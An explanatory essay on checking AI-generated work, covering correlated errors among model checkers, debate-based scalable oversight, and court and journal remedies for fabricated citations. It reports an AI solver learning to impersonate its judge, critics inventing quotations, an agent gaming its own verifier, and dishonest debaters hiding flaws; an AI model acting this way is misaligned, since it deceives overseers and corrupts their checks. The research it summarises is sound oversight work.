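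Models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when from different companies, which suggests that models' remaining errors overlap more as they improve. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because the marking model counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

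The 60% figure describes which wrong answer the models choose, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

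A panel of k judges with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. That comes to 2.2 votes for these nine models, and would reach only about 2.6 with an unlimited number of similar models. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

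Even a unanimous panel was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. The correlation may be different for clear mistakes, such as a wrong sum.

Choosing models from different companies may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs.

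In the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depended on how often each model was wrong. Someone choosing a second checker should therefore look first for an accurate model, and then for one from a different company.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models and finds that all of them got some of the same open-ended mathematics and programming problems wrong. No voting scheme can fix these shared failures, and estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated how common they were by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was almost always right. Checking a report is more like an open-ended problem, because the checker has no list of possible errors to choose from.

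A person who doesn't know the right answers can still expose some shared errors by asking two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and then, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they agree on at least one false answer. Gorbett and colleagues tried three sets of questions and found that between 8% and 37% of the answers a typical pair of models agreed on were false. This method could prove that at least 2% to 11% of the agreed answers were false. It cannot catch a model that consistently has the answer backwards.

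### Accept, reject or escalate

A strong model or a human expert often costs too much to use on everything. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* gives a rule for deciding when to use one. A cheap check, such as a quick verdict from a small model, first gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. **If the score is below a lower threshold, reject the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, accept it. If it is in between, use the expensive check.**

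The thresholds depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose the score equals the probability that the answer is correct. An expensive check costs $10, accepting a wrong answer costs $100, and rejecting a correct one costs $20. Accepting an answer with a score of 0.95 then costs $5 on average (5% of $100), which is less than the $10 check. The cheapest policy here is to accept answers above 0.9, reject those below 0.5 and check the rest.

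If the expensive check costs more than about $17, it is never worth using, and the best policy is to accept everything above 0.83 and reject the rest. Two parties with the same document and the same cheap checker may therefore sensibly treat a doubtful answer differently if one pays more for an expert.

The cheap check saves money only if its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If every answer scored 0.7, every answer would need the expensive check. The rule also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the expensive check. Otherwise, the cheap check could keep accepting wrong answers without anyone noticing.

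In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a model solved 44.2% of them when every step got the expensive check, with an average of 5.32 such checks per puzzle. Under the rule, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 expensive checks, or 46% fewer. With only the cheap check, it solved 33.6%. The rule reduced expensive checks by less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the cheap scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy there with two expensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks.

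This approach catches fewer errors when the checkers tend to make the same mistakes. If the cheap checker gives flawed work a high score, the work will usually never reach the expensive checker, which might miss the error anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares cheap models built for grading with general language models that grade by the same written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one cheap model's confident errors, and passing items from the cheap model to an expensive language model improved the results only slightly.

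### The 24 altered evidence files

Rules can catch some errors better than a model can. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies AI agents that change computer network settings. After each change, the paper's system collects the routers' responses in an evidence file, and another model judges whether the file shows that the change worked.

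The researchers took six valid files and made four altered versions of each. The first contained an outdated snapshot of the network. The second attributed a result to a command not declared for the task. In the third, a later observation contradicted an earlier one. The fourth presented a monitoring summary as a router's raw output.

Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every file three times without being told which ones the researchers had altered. Both accepted all six correct files and all 24 altered ones, so a vote between them would not have caught any of the altered files. A simple rule-based program accepted the six correct files and rejected the 24 altered ones.

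The comparison favours the program, because Zhang and colleagues wrote it to catch exactly these four defects. The program would probably miss other kinds of defect, and a larger model might have noticed some of the four. But the result supports using rules wherever an error has a precise definition. A program can compare dates, add up a column or look up a reference the same way every time. That leaves the model with questions that no rule can settle, such as whether a passage supports a claim.

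### When the producer can consult the checker first

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that authors run their reviewer before submitting a paper. This should reduce errors, but it also makes the same reviewer less useful to anyone who checks the paper afterwards.

Suppose a draft contains ten errors and the producer corrects the six that a checker finds. If the opposing party runs the same checker, the checker will find few of the other four because it has already missed them once, so a clean report is weak evidence that the document is correct. A different checker that also finds 60% of errors would catch 2.4 of the remaining four on average if its misses were independent of the first checker's, but only 1.2 if the correlation between their misses were 0.5.

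A producer can also try to pass the check without fixing the problem, for example by rewording a claim until the warning disappears. Sometimes rerunning the check on the same text is enough, because a model can give different verdicts each time. If a checker catches a particular error 60% of the time and each run is independent, a producer who runs it five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one report that doesn't mention the error.

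Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, looked for this kind of behaviour in an AI agent that designs prediction programs and gives reasons for its choices. If the agent says a variable matters, their checker removes it, retrains the program and tests whether accuracy drops. In one version of the experiment, the agent could test up to four variables per round before committing to its reasons.

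On four of the six datasets, the agent with this access gave fewer reasons and a larger share of them passed. On a credit-scoring dataset, the pass rate rose from 40% to 50%. But on data the agent had not seen, a measure of how much its reasons mattered fell by more than half. Someone who saw only the pass rate would have thought the explanations had improved.

Lee and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it. Most of the changes in pass rates and in the number of reasons were no larger than the differences between two runs of the same setup. The way the checker scores small programs may also explain part of the decline on unseen data.

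The opposing party learns more from a check if the producer could not run it beforehand, or did not know which of several checkers the other side would use. Both conditions are hard to meet when everyone uses the same few chatbots.

### What a poorer and a richer party can buy

An AI review of a paper costs less than $0.50, so almost anyone can afford one. The tenant from the earlier example could give the landlord's brief to a free chatbot and ask it to look for weak arguments. The tenant would then have to decide, without legal training, which of the chatbot's warnings were right.

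The landlord's lawyer can pay for several strong models and has the training to judge their warnings. The extra models may add little, since Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the best model alone did about as well as all nine. The lawyer probably gains more from using the most accurate model, giving it more time and reviewing its results.

Longer checks can be inexpensive. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper or proof and uses less than a tenth of a subscription's weekly allowance. The software itself is free. Its design more than made up for a weak model's poor single verdicts. A poorer party with time and a computer could benefit from the same approach, but OSVerify is designed for mathematics, and a tenant with only a phone could not easily run it.

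Suppose one party checks a document with a free model that finds 60% of the errors, while a richer party uses two stronger models that each find 80%. If the correlation between the stronger models' misses is 0.5, together they would find 88%. In a document with 100 errors, the richer party would find 28 more.

The gap can be much wider when the richer party produces the work. The landlord's lawyer can run the tenant's free chatbot on the brief before filing it and correct the 60 errors it finds. The tenant, using the same chatbot, would then find few of the remaining 40. But when the tenant files a reply, the landlord's lawyer can check it with paid models that the tenant could not use.

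## Debate between AI systems when the sides are unequal

If the tenant's chatbot calls an argument in the landlord's brief unsound and the landlord's chatbot defends it, the judge has to decide which is right. In debate, a procedure for this situation, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers designed it to supervise AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them, but it depends on an opponent finding the flaw, just as a lawsuit does.

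### How one flaw can decide a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to think about passports, but not about beaches, prices or the weather.

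A complete comparison of the two places would branch into a huge tree of arguments and replies. A debate follows a single path through that tree, because each side attacks the point where the other seems weakest, and one flaw is enough to defeat an argument.

Debate saves time for the judge but not for the opponent. The small law firm needed almost five and a half hours to check the landlord's brief, but once it reported one misrepresented source, a judge could confirm the error in about ten minutes.

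The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues add that the debaters must be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger one may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. This is easy to arrange when training AI, because the same model can play both sides, but no one ensures that a landlord and a tenant have equally strong AI systems.

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used equal debaters. A program tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of an image, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Then two players who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels. Both used the same search method with the same amount of computation. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change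 its answer.

### Finding the first disputed step

Refereed computation applies the same idea to calculations. Suppose a company pays two firms to run a program with a million steps, and they report different results. The company can find out which firm is wrong even though it can't run the whole program itself.

Each firm records the state of the program after every step and gives the company a hash of each state, a short code that identifies it. Finding two different states with the same hash is practically impossible, so neither firm can change its records later. The company first compares the hashes for step 500,000. If they match, the first disagreement comes later; otherwise, it comes at that step or earlier. Each comparison halves the range, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so 20 rounds are enough. If the company finds, for example, that the firms agree up to step 617,283 and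 disagree about the next one, it runs that one step itself.

A billion steps would take 30 rounds. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version where the hashes form a tree, and the referee follows the disagreement down the branches instead of collecting a million hashes.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a working system in which a customer has several servers run a Windows program. The customer gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), a later protocol by the same researchers is in commercial use, where it gives competing parties a reason to tell the truth.

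The honest server must still run the entire calculation. If it can run only the first 400,000 steps, it won't detect an error after that point. Spot-checking the other server's records wouldn't help much either, since redoing 10,000 of the million steps, chosen at random, would find a single wrong one only 1% of the time.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Refereed computation needs steps that a machine can check exactly, but debate is also meant for questions that call for human judgement. In the original theory of debate, Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with a reasonable amount of computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. The proof makes the strong assumption that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

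Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. The honest side can win with about T log T steps of its own, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million-step task, that is 20 million steps, give or take a constant factor. People have to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the task is.

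In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The judge and the debaters can also question separate copies of each debater. The copies can't communicate, so a dishonest debater has to keep its answers consistent across all of them.

Human judgements vary, so the researchers also give a version that uses probabilities. In their example, a debater reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent challenges this prediction, the judge asks a group of people, and the debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. This version guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate and taking the majority result improves the odds. It also needs more human judgements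 when small errors in those judgements can change the conclusion.

The theorem has two demanding conditions. The honest side must predict human judgements accurately, and there must be a way to write out the whole argument so that people could check it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

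The theorem is encouraging for a poorer party because the honest side needs enough resources for the task, but not as many as its opponent. If the same held in court, the landlord's larger budget would not disadvantage a tenant who could open and understand every cited case. But the theorem fixes the length of the task in advance, whereas a lawyer can file a longer brief. Checking 90 citations would take the tenant almost 43 hours instead of 14.

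The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover an honest debater that can't do the required work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that, after training, users should trust the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw. But a second debater without the resources to look for flaws would stay silent even if the answer were wrong, and the user would accept it.

### Errors that neither side can locate

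To avoid writing out a whole argument, a debater can break its claim into smaller claims and let the opponent choose one to dispute. The debater then breaks that one down, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debates with human debaters and judges. They reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate (from their post, read aloud in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*). They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

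*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

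Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he has to guess which. If he guesses wrong, everything Alice says from then on is true, and she wins. If he guesses right, she divides that claim's range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. His chance of guessing right six times in a row is one in a million. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so giving Bob the same resources wouldn't help him.

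This trick works less well with citations. A brief that cites 30 cases has only 30 places to look, and someone with access to the cases can check each one. The trick is a bigger threat in long proofs, calculations and computer code, where a second AI model may well be the only affordable checker.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that claim. Human judgement settles the last claim. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimate is, but only if she is right about whether it is too high or too low.

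In the prime number example, Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice can pick one and say that 90% is too low. She will usually be right, but only by ten percentage points. If she then divides that range the same way, Bob's next estimates will be off by about one point. She earns very little because she can't locate the false claim either.

The resources the honest side needs depend on its role. An honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average if it has more computing power and can run strategies as good as the prover's. The extra computing power can be large, because the bound on it contains the factor q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 128 for two claims and 163,840 for five. The bound also grows with the number of rounds and the precision required. It is an upper limit that comes from the method of proof,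 so a real estimator might need much less.

The proof also constructs the estimator for one particular prover by running that prover's strategy repeatedly. A tenant cannot do this with the landlord's paid model.

An honest prover wins against an estimator of any size, provided that it can answer all the smaller claims correctly and that its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof in which all ten steps are essential has ρ = 10.

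If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. In July 2026 they published a corrected definition of stability, after the original led to an error in the main theorem.

### What an honest side needs

The table compares what the theorems require, in each case for the side that is telling the truth.

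| Procedure | What the honest side must be able to do | How strong the dishonest side can be |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Play perfectly with unlimited computing power | Unlimited |
| Refereed computation | Run the whole calculation | Any strength that doesn't allow it to forge hashes |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Take about T log T steps and predict human judgements | Unlimited |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | Use more computing power than the prover and run strategies as good as the prover's | The stronger it is, the more the estimator needs |
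| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | Answer every smaller claim and find a stable argument | Unlimited |

The opposing party in a lawsuit most resembles the estimator, because it has to judge claims that someone else has made. The protocol that deals with obfuscation therefore protects an honest producer from a challenger with far more resources, but doesn't protect an honest challenger when the producer has far more resources.

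The tenant in the earlier example had three citations that no free website could confirm, one of which was fake. If the judge agreed to examine only one, the tenant would have a one-in-three chance of picking the fake. Prover-estimator debate suggests that the tenant would do better to say that each citation has a one-in-three chance of being fake. The landlord's lawyer could answer by producing the rulings. This works only because the lawyer can get copies of the real rulings and the judge can read them. In the prime number example, neither side has comparable evidence to produce.

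Another option is to remove the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single prover convinces a much weaker judge, including for calculations that rely on an outside source such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned to competing provers in 2023 because the main theorems about single provers fail when such a source is involved. A single-prover protocol would have no opponent who could fall short, so the producer and the judge would do all the work.

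### Experiments with human and AI judges

The theorems assume a judge who can reliably settle the final small question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how real judges perform. They recruited 507 people and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about their topic. Each person chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom had three turns of up to 100 words.

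After reading a debate, people were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements, did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

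The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows six models that received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the right answer, which left little room for improvement. When the researchers told judges to start with a general belief that was true in half the cases and false in the rest, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve.

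Debaters have little to teach a judge who can already evaluate the answers as well as they can. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) that debate between models not trained to debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same is true in court, a tenant's free chatbot won't help a judge who spots bad arguments better than it does, though it might save the judge time.

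Debate can also go wrong when the judge is weaker than the debaters, because it may not follow their arguments. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested weaker models as judges on expert-level questions. The judges were right 49.2% of the time after standard debates, and 62.1% of the time when the two advisers could change their minds and worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed. But this method assumes that both advisers want the right answer, which isn't true of a landlord's lawyer who is paid to win.

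### Debate as a way to train AI

Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model rather than to check a finished answer. In their main comparison, one copy of a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems, and another copy argued that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and decided whether the answer was correct. Each copy learned from how often it convinced this judge. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver without a critic.

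The solver without a critic learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts remained more reliable than without one. A solver that learned from the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts reached 77.3%.

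The critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues imposed limits of up to 150 words. When they used a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic made that judge more reliable because the solver could answer false accusations.

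### Testing debaters of unequal strength

Carro and colleagues varied the judge but used the same model for both debaters. Their results show how debate works for judges of different abilities, but not what happens when one debater has a better model, more time or more sources. Identical debaters are also likely to miss the same errors.

In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues used critics that did not learn during training. The solvers did no better than without a critic, and sometimes did worse. A critic that falls behind the solver may offer little protection, but the researchers give few details, and these critics could have failed for other reasons.

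They also matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier or later in training. Early in training, the better-trained side tended to win more. Later solvers beat the same critic more often during roughly the first 40% of training, and the same solver won less often against later critics during the first quarter. But the later solvers also got more problems right, so their wins don't show that stronger debaters can lie more without being caught.

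A direct test could use briefs that each contain a known false citation. One debater would get a strong model and a Westlaw subscription, and the other a free chatbot and free websites. The researchers would randomly assign one of them to defend the false citation, then compare the judge's accuracy when the weaker debater was honest and when the stronger one was. They would also need to measure the judge's accuracy alone. If the judge did better alone than in debates where the weaker debater was honest, the debate itself would be helping the dishonest side.

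## Moving the cost of checking to someone who can bear it

A tenant who cannot open the cited rulings gains little from a better debating procedure. Someone else has to supply the rulings or do the checking. That could be the producer, the court or journal that receives the work, the public, or a stranger who is rewarded for each error they find. In the inspection game, a remedy can change the producer's cost of taking care, the cost of a check, the chance that a check exposes an error, or the producer's loss when it does.

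### A signature that vouches for the sources

The simplest remedy is a promise from the producer. Since June 15, 2026, *In re Amendments to Rule 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026) has required anyone who signs a court filing, whether or not they are a lawyer, to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If the statement is false, a judge can hear the signer and then reprimand them, strike out the document, dismiss the case or make them pay legal fees.

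Signers in Florida already promised that there were good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge". The new promise has no such limit, so a person who honestly believed a chatbot's error has apparently still broken it. The rule leaves unclear whether "accurately cited" means that a case must contain what it is cited for, or only that its name, number and page must be correct.

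A companion order stops Florida's local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI or to certify accuracy separately, as several had begun to do in different ways. The change also partly answers Leitch's objection that disclosure rules put people who use ChatGPT at a disadvantage, because everyone in Florida now signs the same statement, whatever tool they used.

Nobody seems to have compared Florida filings from before and after June. The effect is probably modest, because judges could already penalise fake citations and the rule doesn't make anyone more likely to look for them. Rule 11's similar certification did not stop Peter LoDuca from signing the filing in *Mata v. Avianca*. The promise may most help people who don't know that chatbots invent cases, if somebody explains the risk before they sign.

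However, certification does not help the tenant. When the landlord's lawyer certifies a brief, the tenant has no way to test that promise.

### Copies of every source that is hard to find

The tenant would gain more from a rule that made the producer supply the sources. The lawyer in *Flycatcher*, whose client lost by default, made one of the better arguments for such a rule when he told the judge that invented Westlaw numbers are hard to verify without Westlaw. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* rejects this as an excuse, since he could use Westlaw at a nearby law library, but agrees with the general point. A quick look through Charlotin's database showed that most recent filings with fabricated citations included at least one fake Westlaw number.

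In federal appeals, lawyers must already supply copies of any unpublished rulings they cite that no public database has. Practice Source proposes the same rule for trial courts. It also proposes that Westlaw and Lexis let anyone check whether one of their citation numbers belongs to a real case.

The tenant could not find three of the cases cited in the landlord's brief, of which two were real and one was fake. Under a rule requiring copies of cited rulings, the landlord's lawyer would print the two real ones from Westlaw in a few minutes and have nothing to attach for the third, so the tenant would see which case was fake. The tenant's total time would fall only from about 14 hours to 13, but the tenant could check every real case in the brief.

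A court clerk could also notice the missing copy, without any legal research, and send the filing back, so the rule can protect even a defendant who never appears. The rule makes checking easier, and it also makes it difficult to cite a case without looking it up, because the filer has to find the case to print it.

A producer can still attach a fake opinion, as LoDuca did in *Mata*, but an attached opinion gives the reader far more to test than a bare citation does. Somebody has to read the attached copies to catch a misrepresented source.

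### Bans, fines and people who need the tools

A court or publisher can raise the penalty with very little effort. In May 2026 arXiv clarified that it imposes a one-year ban on authors who post unchecked AI output. After that, it accepts their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence". Examples include references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover chatbot note telling the authors to fill in real numbers.

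Unlike a fine, a ban also penalizes authors who can't pay, but it still depends on someone finding the fake. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcome arXiv's policy but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale. Yin estimates that most fabricated references already get past arXiv's moderators.

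People also disagree about how much a single fake reference proves. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that when authors plainly did not check the AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to 404 Media. That seems too strong for many papers. Even an author who checks can miss a fake, as Maxim Topaz did before he led the Lancet audit. A fake reference shows that nobody opened that source, but it is weaker evidence about the experiments.

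How to handle papers with invented references became a pressing question after an independent analysis found at least one such reference in each of 53 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, lists options including retracting such papers, letting the authors correct them, and rejecting future ones without review. Correction is fairer to an author who made one mistake, but if it is the worst that can happen, an author loses almost nothing by skipping the check.

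Heavy court penalties may also scare people away from AI tools they need. Liu and colleagues note that, according to judges, people without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI but often don't know that it invents cases. A tenant who stops using chatbots for fear of a fine loses help that the landlord's lawyer still has.

Judges can reduce this risk by warning people before fining them, as Hala Jarbou did with Paul Kimmel, and by reserving fines for mistakes anyone could have avoided, such as citing a case without looking it up on a free website. Official guides for people without lawyers could give the warning earlier. In their blog post, Liu and colleagues report that these guides do not mention AI, invented cases or the penalties for citing them. Their example is a New Jersey guide from December 2024. They want courts to add this information and tools for checking citations.

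### Los Angeles and the unopposed debt case

When a defendant never responds, the court has to do the checking, and research in Los Angeles County shows that this can go badly. Defendants there respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the county's Superior Court had granted default judgments to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and collect them.

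Law students checked each company's papers against the requirements of California law, such as proof that the company owns the debt and sued within four years of the last payment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and awarded less in 10%. In 32%, the company should have corrected its papers first.

The court sends up to 30,000 such requests a year to its staff, whose research attorneys have about four minutes for each. In one random sample of 92 requests, the court refused none on these grounds, although the audit found six that it should have refused. Staff already check every request, but they rarely catch the worst defects, so a penalty for false papers does little to deter anyone.

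Worledge's team, most of them at Stanford, worked with the court's judges and lawyers to design a tool called the Default Assistant. It converts the case file, about 55 pages on average, into text and finds the pages relevant to each requirement. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then picks out relevant quotations and tables. A program searches for each one in the original file and discards any it cannot find, which should remove invented quotations. The model uses the rest to write a recommendation with links to the highlighted passages, and a person makes the decision.

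The researchers tested the tool on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Only one of the two groups used the tool, and each completed 204 reviews. The table shows how many defects each group caught and how many sound cases it wrongly rejected.

| Defect | Reviews with the defect | Caught without tool | Caught with tool | Sound cases rejected without tool | Sound cases rejected with tool |
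|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court should refuse judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Court should award less | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Company should correct its papers | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

The first row's improvement in catching defects comes from a single case, so it could easily be due to chance. The gain on inflated amounts is larger, from 11 of 18 to 17 of 18. Over all seven requirements, the tool raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut reviewing time by 25.9%. On average, students needed almost six minutes per case without the tool and a little over four with it, which is about what the court can spare.

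Even the students without the tool caught most of the worst defects, while the court had caught none of the six in its sample. The students had a checklist and more time, and the researchers acknowledge that the checklist alone may improve accuracy. A court that couldn't afford the software might get much of the benefit by giving its staff the checklist.

In the most serious category, the tool's users still made about 17 wrong refusals for every nine correct ones, because sound cases were so much more common. A wrong refusal delays a company that can answer it, while a wrong judgment can take part of someone's wages when they never heard about the case. The students corrected most of the tool's mistakes, but they also accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

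The Default Assistant checks facts about debts but does not look up legal citations. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar screen for citations that would flag problems at or before filing. Daily Journal's *can ai reduce the work it creates* describes a broader version that would fetch filings from the court's system and link each finding to the record. Stanford University (2026) said in August that the next phase was to test the new tools inside the Los Angeles court.

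This kind of screening raises the chance that a check exposes an error, without requiring the defendant to do anything. Of the remedies, it best suits a party who can't check anything, though the court still has to pay people to review the warnings.

### Screening papers without accusing the innocent

A false alarm can do more harm in science, where it can look like an accusation of misconduct, than in a debt case, where it inconveniences a company. ACL used a program only to flag suspicious references in its accepted papers for 2026, and senior organisers then investigated each one by hand. ACL rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference, although some authors may already have made travel plans. The rejected papers have to be resubmitted through the normal process.

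NeurIPS took a riskier approach with its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view. It used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) and to request evidence of substantial human work for another 123. The organisers ran several analyses beforehand to rule out significant numbers of false positives.

A false reference is a much safer basis for a penalty than a suspicious style, because an author can answer a mistaken flag on a genuine reference by producing the cited paper but has no such proof when Pangram wrongly flags their writing. If people wrote 700 of the roughly 970 submissions, and Pangram misjudged 1% of those, seven innocent authors would face rejection or a demand for evidence.

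ICLR, another machine learning conference, requires authors both to disclose their use of language models and to take responsibility for whatever the models produce. It rejects papers that use language models extensively without disclosing it.

Most of this screening checks only whether sources exist, which is its most serious limit. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from research tools that retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. These tools almost never invent references. Their remaining errors are small mistakes in the details and real papers cited for claims they don't support. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for late November carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". If that turns out to be right, existence checks will find fewer and fewer errors, and they will still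 miss misrepresented sources.

Existence checks would still be worth running because they cost little and leave people more time to read. But if a court paid only for these checks, it would cover the cheapest part of the work.

### Free case law in Canada

The public, or the legal profession on its behalf, can also pay for access. Canada's law societies, which regulate lawyers, fund CanLII, a free legal database covering every Canadian jurisdiction. Liu and colleagues argue that because CanLII is available, Canadian courts can reasonably expect even people without lawyers to check whether a case exists. An American court can't fairly expect this when a ruling is available only on Westlaw.

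A more complete free database would also make a failed search stronger evidence that a case is fake. Each case the tenant couldn't find on CourtListener had a one-in-three chance of being fake. If the database had 999 of every 1,000 real rulings, the chance would be about 97%. The tenant could then go to the judge with some confidence, and automated checkers would raise fewer false alarms.

Free access to court opinions makes it cheaper for both the producer and the opposing party to check citations. It also leaves the producer less excuse for citing an invented case. Liu's team also wants official versions of opinions with standard page numbers, which would make pincites easier to check.

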